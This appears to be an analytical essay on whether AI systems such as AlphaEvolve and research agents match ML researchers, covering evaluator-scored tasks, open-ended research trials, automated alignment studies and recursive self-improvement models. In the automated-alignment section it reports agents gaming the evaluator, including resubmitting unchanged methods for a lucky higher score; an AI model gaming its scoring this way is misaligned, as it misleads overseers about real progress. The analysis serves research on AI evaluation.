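Even a well-run trial would only show how a search compares with engineers on a task that has an automatic score. Concluding that the search matches machine-learning (ML) researchers takes a further argument, which people rarely spell out. It has three steps:

1. The system did better than expert work on a scored task.
2. Tasks of that kind are part of ML research.
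3. So the system matches researchers on that part of their work, or on all of it.

The first step holds for finished work, such as a published record or a rule in production, but may not hold for what the same experts could do with more time.

The second step clearly holds for kernels, which engineers at AI companies are paid to tune. It holds less clearly for the other results. Scheduling data-centre jobs is systems engineering that AI companies happen to need, and the 48-multiplication scheme is mathematics with no known use in training.

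The third step has most of the problems. A system that beats experts at choosing block sizes has matched them at that task, but whether it matches them at research depends on what else research involves.

### Who did which part of the work

A research project has roughly six parts, and the table shows who did each of them in AlphaEvolve's three best-known projects.

| Part | Matrix schemes | Scheduling rule | Training kernel |
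|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | people | people | people |
| Building the evaluator | people | people, who also built the simulator | people |
| Proposing changes | AlphaEvolve, with some human ideas for certain sizes | AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
| Running them | AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
| Interpreting the result | people, who found the symmetries and removed the complex numbers | people, who read the formula and tested it on new workloads | nothing published |
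| Judging its worth | people, who still disagree | people, who decided to deploy it | people, who decided to deploy it |

AlphaEvolve did the two parts in the middle. Novikov and colleagues divide the work the same way in their white paper's overview diagram, which has the label "Human defines 'What?'" on one side and leaves the "How?" to AlphaEvolve.

Code search automates two of the six stages of research, but those two took about 42% of research time in the Berkeley team's survey. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, gives similar evidence. According to The Decoder, METR interviewed two of its most active contributors and estimated that each 1% speedup had taken about 16 hours of human work. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. A system that can test bad ideas with little human effort therefore takes over much of researchers'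 work.

### Valuable tasks that experts had already worked on

The first argument for counting these wins is the choice of tasks. Novikov and colleagues picked parts of Google's systems that run constantly, so even a small gain adds up. Specialists had already worked on the scheduling rule and the kernel, and Google put both replacements into production. Pushmeet Kohli, Google DeepMind's head of science, spoke of "substantial impact" in *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, a May 2025 Scientific American article that first appeared in *Nature*.

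Kohli has an obvious interest, but Mario Krenn, who leads a laboratory at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, was just as enthusiastic. He considered AlphaEvolve the first successful demonstration of new discoveries by general-purpose language models. Most earlier AI successes in science, such as the protein-structure system AlphaFold, relied on an algorithm people had built for one task. Even Davis, who doubted the importance of the mathematics, found the practical gains impressive, though he said Google had published too little for him to judge them in depth.

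The range of problems that can be scored may also grow. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, point out that public benchmarks already exist for many kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and flattery. They propose building a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. If models can write good evaluators, people will have one less part of the research to do. So far this is only a proposal, and the many loopholes in human-written evaluators suggest that writing good ones won't be easy.

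### Tasks that people chose because they had a score

Simon Frieder, a mathematician and AI researcher at Oxford, told the same magazine that AlphaEvolve would probably apply only to the "narrow slice" of tasks that people can present as problems to solve through code. Davis quotes him approvingly and calls the label "general-purpose" the exact opposite of the truth. Frieder's description still fits, although the slice is wider than it looked in May 2025. It now includes caches, compilers, databases and encryption, but each of those tasks came with a program to edit and a number to improve.

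Novikov and colleagues say they focused on mathematics, computer science and system optimisation because problems in these fields typically allow automatic scoring. The tasks are therefore not a random sample of ML researchers' work, and a high success rate on them is little evidence of how well evolutionary code search would do on the rest of that work.

Feedback on these tasks was also exact, fast or both. A matrix multiplication scheme is either right or wrong, and a kernel takes a fraction of a second to time. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) contrasts this with pre-training, the long first stage of building a language model, where it is expensive to find out whether a change will still help at full scale. A search that needs thousands of attempts is practical when each attempt costs cents, but not when each occupies thousands of chips for weeks, as it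 would for some of the most important decisions in ML.

Most human attempts fail, as the NanoGPT interviews show, so critics' objection that the search tried many candidates for each success is weaker than it seems. The number of failures affects the cost of a result and the risk that the winner was lucky, but a good kernel is no worse because 5,000 earlier candidates were bad.

A better objection is that the AI systems' ideas are less deep than people's. Cunningham and Shetty compare contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun. People contributed Muon, a new optimiser that cut training time by 21% and has since spread to much larger models. Two patches from AI systems cut it by about 1.2% and 0.9%, one by replacing slow Python loops with library calls and the other by merging two operations on the chip. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI systems because people had already made the big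 gains before these patches. Over 77 records, training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.4, an average of about 4% per record, but recent human improvements may well have been smaller. Still, AlphaEvolve's engineering results look more like the two patches than like Muon.

### Two research questions without a score

The most direct test of the other parts of research comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading ML conference, but not yet made public, so an AI agent couldn't look up the answers. The agent had to answer each question and write its own paper. One of the original paper's authors, who had spent months on the same problem, then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

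One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resembles the data a tabular model can handle. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, rented GPUs and web access. These weren't evolutionary searches, and no evaluator told the agents how close they were to an answer.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. People had to patch one bug in the surrounding software, and they later extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. This surprised the experts, because nine of eleven collaborators had predicted before the results were known that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

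The research went badly, with the persona paper scoring 2 and the other paper 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. Both agents started with hypotheses that the reviewers found reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, then dropped them after small, weak experiments. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried several signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, a conclusion that the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

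Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to get reviews from other AI systems, which gave them a kind of evaluator. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the points that the human experts raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without starting again. This matters for the hope that models will write their own evaluators, because an AI reviewer that could tell good research from bad could guide a search. But both papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reviewer can recognize good research or would reject everything.

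Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. The reviewers had also answered the question in their own way and were coauthors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues say that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. To check that the software around the model hadn't caused the weaknesses, they repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. It found better data but showed most of the same weaknesses, and it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days.

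The study also lacks the most useful human baseline, a competent researcher given the same question and six days. The original authors took months. NeurIPS rejects most human submissions too, so a rejection alone doesn't show that an agent is worse than the average researcher, though a "strong reject" for unsound reasoning is stronger evidence that it is.

### Automated researchers beside 28 people

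Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested the same model on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Here the agents had a score, and five of them worked in parallel on one kind of bad behaviour at a time, such as flattery or deception, in a small language model. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agents could see a shared leaderboard and extend one another's code, so the set-up resembles an evolutionary search with more knowledgeable participants.

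The evaluator used three to five benchmarks for each behaviour. For each benchmark it calculated

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score),

where 1 is a perfect score, and then took the geometric mean. If a method closes 40%, 40% and 10% of the gaps, it scores about 25%, slightly below the ordinary average of 30%. If it fails to improve one benchmark at all, it scores zero. This makes it hard to win by fitting a single test. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

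The human baseline was 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on one of the behaviours. They had up to eight hours to write down a method, which the team then implemented. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues rightly say that they "do not treat this as a direct comparison". The researchers had one attempt each, about four per behaviour, and never saw a result. The agents scored roughly 150 methods per behaviour and kept the best, which partly selects for luck. Even by the 6.4-hour mark, they had probably tried 20 methods or more. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's abilities. Researchers who could have run their code once would surely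 have fixed some of the failed ideas. The paper also notes that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better.

In another experiment, the team started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. For problems with good benchmarks, an expert's first idea seems to add little once the agents can read the literature and run tests. The agents weren't especially original. On the flattery problem, 98% of their methods were versions of one published approach. But a language model rated the novelty of the winning method at 39 out of 100 and that of the human ideas at 36, so by this rough measure the human ideas were no more original.

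The evaluator still needed protection against cheating, which Chen and colleagues found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. The agents' top methods also beat the untrained models on unseen benchmarks.

In another test, closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. That is a strong result for about 2,400 examples and 60 hours, although the search had optimised for this kind of audit and Anthropic's training presumably had many other goals.

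Both studies, published weeks apart, used Claude Opus 4.8 for their main experiments. The model did well when people had supplied the benchmarks and poorly when it had to decide what would count as an answer. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the tasks and software also differed, but the results suggest that success on scored tasks doesn't carry over to research as a whole.

Timing a kernel reveals whether it is slow, but errors in unscored research can be harder to detect. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes fuzzy tasks whose results are hard for anyone to check. Automated work on these tasks could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that both people and machines miss.

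### Whether the gains compound

Even a system that doesn't match researchers could matter a great deal if each improvement helped produce the next. AlphaEvolve is part of such a feedback loop, since it runs on Gemini and its kernel sped up Gemini's training, but how much the loop matters depends on how strong it is.

The kernel saved about 1% of Gemini's training time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, the kernel's saving, though useful, equals about three days of the field's progress. The estimate counts operations and the kernel saves time, but both kinds of saving let the same chips do more training.

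Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in staff or computing. In their model, better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if

(return to research) × (research effort per unit of capability) × (capability per unit of efficiency) > 1.

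They put the first factor at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, and get about 6.5 for the third factor. The middle factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

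They estimate that each point on the index actually raises productivity by 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to reach the threshold. At 9% per point, the product of the three factors is about 0.6. A 1% gain in efficiency then raises the index by 0.065 points and research productivity by about 0.6%, so the effect shrinks with each cycle.

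These figures are rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, since it comes from a staff survey. The fourfold gain also refers to Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from a different model. Both problems could make the 9% figure too high, but it is also an average over a period when AI's usefulness was rising quickly, so the latest value may be higher. In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

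The paper also explains why gains like AlphaEvolve's could speed up progress only temporarily. Some improvements have a low ceiling. For example, a kernel that already runs at 50% of the chip's maximum speed can at most double in speed. If AI improves only some of the algorithms in a system, the others eventually take up most of the running time and limit the overall speedup, an effect known as Amdahl's law. Models could also keep getting better at optimisation tasks that have a score without improving much at anything else.

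Cunningham and Shetty describe the fading with a model of people and robots picking apples. The robots are cheap but can reach only the lower branches. If λ is the share of apples within their reach, then

apples left = λ · e^(−h − a) + (1 − λ) · e^(−h),

where h and a stand for the work that people and robots have done. Suppose a tree has 100 apples, 60 of them within reach, and people have already picked half at every height. That leaves 30 low apples and 20 high ones. The robots soon pick the 30, and after that running them again achieves nothing. Only people, or taller robots, can get the other 20. Each new generation of models would then bring a jump in progress and not a lasting increase in speed, unless the jump itself makes the next robots much taller.

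Cunningham and Shetty cite AlphaEvolve's kernel and scheduling rule as examples of agents improving on well-studied problems. They guess that in early 2026 an agent could make as much progress on such a problem as a professional makes in about a week, though elsewhere in the article they say a month. They acknowledge that, in practice, people's discoveries make new easy improvements possible, but their model leaves this out.

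AI companies have the best data on whether research is speeding up. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that the model is "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers" and doesn't cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. An earlier Anthropic model had already made training code 52 times as fast, so the company doesn't treat a huge win on a scored task as equivalent to matching a researcher.

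Outsiders can't easily check that judgement. For an earlier risk report in February 2026, Anthropic showed METR some results of its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, but these were not for publication. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could release without revealing much, such as how they divide research spending between staff and computing, and what share of their technical advances came from AI. They also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.
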